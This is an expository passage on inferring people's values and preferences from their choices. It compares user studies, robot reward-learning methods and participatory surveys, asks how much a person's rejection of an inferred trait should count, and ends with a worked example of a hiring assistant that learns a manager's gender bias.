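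Yun and colleagues also included decoy answers. Participants rated unlabelled answers to personal questions, such as what love means to them, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Answers based on their chats averaged 4.8, and answers based on their survey scores averaged 4.6. Answers based on random values averaged 3.7, and answers written to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.3. People can recognise something of themselves, but they also rated the answers based on random values above the middle of the scale. Some said those answers were nice, or general enough to fit anybody. The ratings also reflect style as well as values, because participants judged both whether they agreed with an answer and whether it sounded like them.

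### A kebab, a puppet master and national security

After the blind comparison, participants could read the model's reason for every answer and dispute it. These conversations show more about the reasons for a rejection than the totals do.

One man rated the importance of being wealthy at 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, and its stated evidence included a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. "[W]hy is this related to wealth? It feels super forced," he objected. He was right about the evidence, since rich and ambitious people eat kebabs too. The survey results also support him, however well he knows himself. The survey asks about wealth in three ways, and across participants the model's three answers were inconsistent with one another, while people's own answers were fairly consistent. The model was evidently not measuring one stable thing. A designer should discard an inference like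 this one and check other people's profiles for the same mistake.

Another man disagreed with the model about power. He had given 2 to the statement that it is important to have the power to make people do what one wants, and the model gave him 5. The model's explanation was that he liked to "psychoanalyse" the chatbot and provoke reactions from it. Nobody disputed that he did this, and the explanation sounded like him, but they disagreed about how strong a wish for control it showed. The account quoted in the paper describes somebody "curious about the strings", not a "puppet master". More chats like these would not settle this, because people who enjoy reactions and people who want control would both tease a chatbot. It would help to know what he does when he could actually get someone to obey him.

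A third participant accepted the model's rating over his own. He had rated his country's security and stability as important, at 5, but the model rated it 2 because he didn't seem to think about it. The topic had never come up in his chats. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it."

Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. He might instead have discovered something about himself, and he said elsewhere that the model sometimes captured his real position better than the survey had. But the model had no evidence on this question. It had inferred indifference from his silence, and people often don't think about things they value until they might lose them. A person can live in a stable country for years without mentioning that stability to a chatbot. His first answer is therefore more credible than his second,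 and recording his agreement as confirmation would have replaced a value he reported with the model's guess. Asking him again a few weeks later might have shown whether the change lasted, but nobody did.

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, a later account of the study, that some other participants also found the explanations so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. Several noticed that they were doing it.

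*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) showed three people profiles of how they liked software to consult them, inferred from how they had used it. All three generally agreed with their profiles. One woman had acted on only about half of the marks she saw in the interface, but said she valued having them available anyway. A model that learned only from her clicks would have underestimated how much she wanted them.

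Sometimes the person's rating and the model's measured different things. A historian had rated caring for nature 5, and the model gave her a 2. She considered the 2 fair in a sense, because she cared a lot but wasn't doing much about it. Both ratings can be right if hers describes what she values and the model's describes what she does. The model should have recorded both, because an average of 3.5 would describe neither.

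### Learned models against written rules

An older experiment, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues, 2019), gave people a more demanding comparison. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. The charity wanted an algorithm to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipients would each have a model of their own views, and the algorithm would count each model's choice as a vote.

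Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed on attributes such as travel time, the number of people served, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The researchers used these answers to fit a model with one weight per attribute. In a separate session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to the attributes. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model.

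Some people changed their views as a result of writing rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While assigning points, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used the new comparisons to check whether this worked in different cases. If a results page had shown a small weight on size after the first session and the volunteer had rejected it, the rejection would have reflected a decision about future choices more than a description of past ones.

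In the last step, 15 people compared the two models without being told which was which. They saw graphs of both and went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Some could have recognized their rules, since many of the written rules rose in steps and the learned ones in straight lines, but recognition evidently didn't determine the result. The learned model did have an advantage for many people because they had worked on it last, so it reflected their current thinking, including anything they had learned from writing the rules.

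Lee and colleagues tested both models, the learned one and the written rules, on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 participants. The learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, the rules did better for three, and the two tied for one.

Four of the five who chose their own rules preferred how the rules handled the attributes. The learned models had picked up patterns these people disagreed with, such as giving steadily more priority to larger organisations. Their rejections resemble the woman's complaint about fitness, but they could offer a complete alternative that the researchers could test.

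The fifth participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose rules that predicted 76% of his answers instead of a learned model that predicted 90%. He didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons, and thought that a policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. The 14-point difference doesn't show that he chose wrongly, because the test measured how well predictions matched the answers he didn't trust.

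## Methods that use a rejection to learn

The man who ran the shelter could replace the model he rejected with his own rules, but most people who reject a trait on a results page only say "no". A designer can ignore that answer, delete the trait, treat the answer as uncertain evidence, or ask another question that distinguishes between the possible reasons for it. Ignoring the answer is defensible if the system only has to predict choices, and deleting the trait makes sense if the person means "don't act on this". Neither helps the designer find out whether the trait drove the person's choices.

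### What a "no" is worth

Suppose a model credits 1,000 people with an unflattering trait, such as favouring fit people. The trait is real for half of them and an artefact of confounded attributes for the other half. Suppose also that people reject it 80% of the time when it is real and 95% of the time when it is an artefact. With these invented numbers, the answers would look like this:

| Answer | Trait is real | Trait is an artefact | Share of answers that are correct |
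|---|---|---|---|
| "That isn't me" | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| "That's me" | 100 | 25 | 80% |

When someone rejects the trait, the chance that it is an artefact rises only from 50% to 54%, because nearly everyone rejects the trait whether or not they have it. If they accept it, the chance that it is real rises to 80%, because few people admit to an unflattering trait they don't have.

Deleting the trait after every rejection would correct 475 profiles but make 400 less accurate, while ignoring every rejection would leave those 475 wrong. A program that treats a rejection as uncertain evidence would lower its confidence in the trait from 50% to 46% and use later choices to decide whether the trait is right. The experiment with editable profiles also suggests giving edits limited influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues set $\mu$, which controls how much edits count relative to choices, to 2 in the live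 version. For dilemmas, they later found that values between 0.01 and 1 predicted best in nearly every test.

Flattering traits reverse the pattern, because people accept them easily. If people accept "you are generous" 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is an artefact, and the two are equally likely at the start, an acceptance raises the chance that the trait is real from 50% to only 54%. A rejection raises the chance that it is an artefact from 50% to 80%.

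If a program deletes the traits people reject and keeps the ones they accept, its profiles will make people look better than they are. With these numbers, it would delete 80% of the real unflattering traits and keep 80% of the false flattering ones. Asking the same question again would not help much, since someone who denied a trait out of embarrassment will probably deny it again.

New dilemmas in which only fitness varies are much more informative. Suppose people with the trait save the fitter person in 90% of these dilemmas, and people without it do so in 50%. The designer shows each person five dilemmas and attributes the trait to anyone who saves the fitter person at least four times. This rule would correctly classify about 92% of people with the trait and 81% of those without it. Believing everyone's answer to "Is this you?" would correctly classify 20% of people with the trait and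 95% of those without it.

The extra dilemmas still need an "equally" button for people who are indifferent. They also work better if people don't know what the dilemmas are testing. A woman who has just denied favouring fit people may save the less fit person to prove her point, so the designer should mix these dilemmas with others and show them before the results page.

### Attributes a person may have overlooked

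In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) let a robot decide which attribute the new questions should test. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup to show it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, just as choices in a dilemma look the same whether a person doesn't care about a symbol or fails to notice it.

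Their method, ambiguity-sensitive querying, looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations:

1. The program measures how much each feature varies, for example the distance to the laptop.
2. It compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators, some of whom tried to control the feature and some of whom ignored it.
3. It calculates which set of features the person most probably neglected. A language model has already removed those that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
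4. The robot names the neglected features, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.
5. The program fits the reward to both sets of demonstrations. It relies on the new ones for the named features and on the original ones for everything else.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then had twelve people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance in one, first performed the task as it currently understood it in another, and named the feature it was uncertain about in the third. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's behaviour, as a fraction of the range of rewards among the test movements.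 Naming the feature improved behaviour by 0.021, while the other two conditions worsened it by 0.018 and 0.016.

The gain depended on the last step of the method. When the program gave all demonstrations the same weight, naming the feature led to a loss of 0.017. When it assumed in all three conditions that people had concentrated on the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation did change people's behavior, since most reported concentrating on the named feature and they controlled the others less tightly. But the evidence that it improves the learned reward is fairly weak.

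The study also couldn't test whether the method separates neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues told participants in advance that all four goals mattered, including keeping away from electronics, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop. They suggest that a robot could first ask whether the uncertain features matter, then request demonstrations only for those that do. But the language model's filter keeps only features that a typical person would care about, so the robot would never ask about an unusual personal value.

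This method suits the woman who objects to a weight of zero for pregnancy because she never saw the symbol. It wouldn't help much with her complaint about fitness. In her first ten pairs, the younger person was always the fitter one, so her choices would look as consistent on fitness as on age, and the program could easily infer that she had paid careful attention to both. New demonstrations also can't expose someone who is hiding a tendency, because that person can demonstrate acceptable behaviour. Someone who admits the tendency but doesn't want the robot to copy it would do the same, so the robot would behave as either person wished without learning whether its teacher was hiding the tendency or admitting it.

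In their follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the new demonstrations with forced choices between two movements. The program keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. These pairs tend to differ on the neglected features, much as the crossed pairs separated youth from fitness.

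In simulations, the resulting behaviour earned 13.0% more reward than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in one setting with two neglected features. In a study with twelve people, the better-chosen questions and a sentence naming the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and using them together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found the questions easier with that sentence. The researchers again told participants what mattered, and gave the program the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the program had to work out the list itself, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the person had taught well.

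Telling people to focus on one feature can hide how they weigh it against others. When the simulated users looked only at one neglected feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because their answers contained no information about that balance. One participant complained of not knowing "how much to prioritize" the named feature. If a survey told the woman to focus on fitness, her answers might show which person she would save if only fitness mattered, but not whether fitness had influenced her when age was also visible. To find out whether a disputed weight is an artefact, a designer should use well-chosen pairs without the instruction.

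Sometimes the feature that matters isn't on the program's list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a robot estimates how well its known features explain a person's correction. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person repeatedly moves the robot's arm from above the laptop to a distance that feels comfortable. A neural network learns a quantity that decreases along each path, and the robot adds this quantity to its list of features.

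This could help someone who rejects a profile because it leaves out their actual reason, such as whether a kidney patient has any dependents. But the robot asks for help only when its known features fail to explain the correction. If fitness happens to predict the woman's choices well, the program can't detect that anything is missing. A rejection could signal the omission, if the program then asks what the profile left out.

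### Changing the scene

A correction to a robot can be as ambiguous as a choice. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move virtual objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot's path and posture can't explain the correction, because they haven't changed.

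They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and, beside it, a cup that the robot could ignore. When the corrections moved the robot, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had originally stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the corrections moved the laptop, a model that represents the robot's position relative to each object learned approximately the right rule. Two models that had to learn these relative positions marked too wide an area as unacceptable, and an older model without enough information about the scene failed.

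Ngui and colleagues also trained the models to take the laptop into account only when the robot was carrying an open cup. For closed cups, they supplied examples labelled "no preference", in which every position was equally good. Two of the models then learned to be almost indifferent to the laptop when the cup was closed. Such examples serve the same purpose as an "equally" button, and they can limit the indifference to particular circumstances.

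For moral dilemmas, the woman could similarly edit the people in a pair until she changed her mind about whom to save. If swapping their ages changed her decision and swapping their fitness didn't, her answers would support giving all the weight to youth. This could separate misattribution from a real preference, even if all her original pairs were confounded. Adding a "no preference" option could also identify a forced tie-break.

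But an edit is partly a person's statement about what she would do, so its accuracy depends on whether she knows this and is willing to show it. Someone hiding a preference for fit people would say that fitness made no difference. The robot experiment couldn't reveal such problems, because Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves. They plan to study which corrections people make when they can move either the robot or the objects.

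### Asking which attribute mattered

The most direct question is which attribute decided a choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added this question to comparisons between two ways of driving a car. They treat the answer as evidence that can be wrong. If $\delta_f$ is the difference between the options on feature $f$ and $\theta_f$ is its weight, the probability that someone names $f$ is

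$$P(\text{names } f) = \frac{e^{\beta\theta_f|\delta_f|}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\theta_k|\delta_k|}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably people name the feature that contributed most.

The woman's choices on the ten confounded pairs fit a weight of 2.20 on youth alone and the same weight on fitness alone equally well. With $\beta = 1$, she would name youth 90% of the time under the youth profile and 10% under the fitness profile, so a single answer of "youth" favours the youth profile by nine to one.

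This calculation allows for careless answers but not for a preference for respectable ones. Suppose youth sounds like a better reason than fitness, which we can represent by adding 2 to its exponent. A person who cared only about fitness would now name youth 45% of the time, and someone who cared only about youth would name it 99% of the time. An answer of "youth" would therefore favour the youth profile by only about two to one. Repeating the question would make the program more confident without correcting the bias, unless its model included the extra 2.

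Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students, who answered 20 questions with the follow-up about features and 20 without. When the students later compared how the resulting cars drove, they chose the one trained with the follow-up 74% of the time. This is better evidence than people liking a profile, because the students judged what the car did. But the two methods also used different comparisons. With the follow-up, the program tended to select pairs that differed on only a few features, and such pairs are informative even if nobody explains their choice. In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons much more consistently with this method.

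The students could skip the question about features. In simulations with one set of true weights, the program gave nearly correct weights a probability of about 0.6. This rose to about 0.8 when people could say "I don't know" if several features contributed about equally, but it fell to 0.23 when the program also used a prediction of these answers to choose its questions.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) takes a related approach, with separate questions about each feature. In its example, a person says which of two mushrooms they prefer overall, then which one's size they prefer. In a dilemma, such questions could show that the woman likes youth and, if they allow the answer, that she has no view about fitness. They would not show how much either feature had influenced her original choice.

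Written reasons give people more freedom, but programs can rely on them too heavily. Hwang and colleagues, who used stated reasons to separate a cube's size from its colour, also simulated tasks in which they drew reasons at random, with better odds for those that had contributed most to the choice. Their model was right in about 66% of comparisons in an unfamiliar task, against 55% for a model without reasons. The simulated reasons were sometimes incomplete, but never self-serving. If a man saved someone because she was fit but wrote "because she is younger", the method would shift the weight from fitness to youth.

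Asking people for their reasons can therefore separate misattribution from a real preference when they know their motives and are willing to report them. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer also lets people who broke a tie respond truthfully. But the questions can't distinguish a sincere but mistaken answer from a dishonest one, and they don't cover whether the person wants a system to follow the reason.

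People may also object sooner if the questions themselves reveal what the model has inferred. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes a robot that chooses its questions partly to show people what it has learned. In simulations and user studies, questions chosen only to inform the robot revealed no more about its learning than random questions did, and questions chosen only to reveal its learning gave it no more information about people's preferences than random ones. A method that balanced the two aims achieved both. For a value profile, such questions would attach an objection to a particular case, which is easier to investigate than a "no" to the whole profile. They could also influence the answers, as the Moral Machine's preset sliders may have done.

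### Choices that conflict with written reasons

A program can look for disagreements before anyone sees a profile. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could write a reason for each one they supported. Of these, 876 gave at least one reason.

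To infer values from the points alone, Liscio and colleagues decided which of five values were relevant to each policy, then gave each value the points of all the policies it was relevant to. They judged cost-effectiveness relevant to all six policies, so it received 100 points from everyone and came first or joint first in every profile, however people had divided their points. A participant who rejected "you care most about cost" would have been rejecting a result that the method gave everyone.

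Their combined method gives priority to the written reasons. If someone supports a policy and mentions only self-determination, the program can stop counting that person's points for the policy towards cost-effectiveness. Two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both made. On those 122, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method based on points alone. This is a modest success, because the evaluators had also read the reasons, and a method that used only the reasons did almost as well. Nobody asked the participants whether the inferred values were right.

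Liscio and colleagues also proposed seeking clarification first from the participants whose points and reasons imply the most different rankings of values. These participants would say whether the program had interpreted their reasons correctly, and their answers would be used to improve its interpretation of everyone's text. The researchers simulated this with labels that annotators had already given the reasons, adding 39 participants at a time. The strategy worked no better than picking participants at random.

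The program tended to pick people who had written very little, because of how it measures the distance between two rankings. It adds 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. With five values there are ten pairs, so someone whose reasons mention no values has a ranking made up entirely of ties, at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. Someone whose reasons contradict their choices about one pair scores only 2. The program would therefore question the first person before the second. A better measure would count only pairs in opposite order, so that leaving values unmentioned would not count as disagreement.

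Asking people whether the program understood their text can reveal a misreading, which is one source of misattribution. If the program read the text correctly, the person may think a policy serves different values from those the researchers assigned to it, may have chosen for one reason and then written down a different, respectable one, or may value something without acting on it. Liscio and colleagues suggest inviting such people to reflect, then to change their choices or add to their reasons. That would show which view they endorse after reflection, but not what motivated the original choice. It also wouldn't reveal that someone had been forced to break a tie unless they could say they had been indifferent.

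### Whether choices or considered views should govern

A model can correctly infer a trait that the person doesn't welcome. Suppose the woman keeps saving the fitter person when only fitness varies, doesn't use the "equally" button, and admits the tendency. But after thinking about it, she says that no machine should choose this way. More data about her motives would not settle whether a system acting for her should follow her choices or her considered view.

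Liscio and colleagues favour considered views, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. On this account, if the woman would never count fitness as a reason to save anyone, her tendency is a fact about her behaviour and not one of her values. There is also a practical reason to favour considered views. A person who acts on a tendency may notice it and stop, but a system could repeat it in thousands of decisions. Considered views also usually come with reasons that other people can examine and dispute.

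One argument for following choices is that admirable views are easy to state. Someone may sincerely say that they want to read more foreign news, skip it every day for a year, and be annoyed by an app that keeps recommending it. Choices can also contain knowledge that a person can't put into words. An experienced nurse who repeatedly sees one kind of patient first may be responding to a real sign of danger, and a rule based only on the nurse's stated reasons would omit that sign. Overruling choices also risks paternalism, because a company that may do so in favour of "considered views" has to decide which views count as considered. People's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, so the company could often find an account that suits it.

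Liscio and colleagues acknowledge a deeper objection based on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral choices come from intuition more than deliberation. If so, the reason a person writes down may be a justification they came up with after choosing. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are trying to support legitimate public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This defence is reasonable for energy policy, where citizens have to justify their proposals to each other, but less convincing for an app that recommends films.

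Part of the conflict disappears if people choose between ways the system could behave. Basu and colleagues report from earlier research that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually want one that drives more defensively. It would therefore be a mistake to copy their driving or to accept their general opinion about how the car should drive. Their choices between the car's possible behaviours are better evidence of what they want. Similarly, the woman could compare what a system that ignores fitness and one that copies her would do in particular cases. If she still prefers the one that ignores fitness, her past choices are a weak reason to overrule her.

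A person's preference carries less authority when other people bear the consequences. Suppose a manager repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman who are equally qualified, and picks the man 90% of the time. In 80% of the pairs only the man has an unbroken career, and in the other 20% only the woman does. A hiring assistant learns from these choices and shows the manager a strong weight on being male. The manager deletes that weight.

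If the assistant removes gender from the data and fits the model again, part of the bias shifts to career history. The manager picked the candidate with the unbroken career in 74% of pairs, because that candidate was usually the man, so the new model gives an unbroken career a weight of about 1.05. An assistant that always recommends the higher-scoring candidate will recommend the man in 80% of pairs. The profile no longer includes gender, and the manager may believe that the problem is gone.

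Keeping gender in the model during fitting avoids this. From the pairs in which the woman has the unbroken career, the model learns to put all the weight on gender and none on career history. If the assistant then leaves gender out when it scores candidates, it will rate these equally qualified men and women the same. It can do this whether the manager disowns the bias or is only embarrassed by it. But the manager may keep rejecting women without consulting the assistant, and deleting the gender weight would then destroy evidence those women could use.

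The manager's considered view should therefore control what the assistant does only within limits that protect the candidates. Endorsing the bias would not give the manager a better claim to have the assistant act on it. To protect candidates, the manager also shouldn't be able to erase the original choices or the weights fitted to them. Keeping those records creates a privacy risk, especially since an inferred bias may be an artefact. An employer could let only an independent auditor see them, and the auditor would check the weight against pairs that separate gender from career history before accusing anyone.
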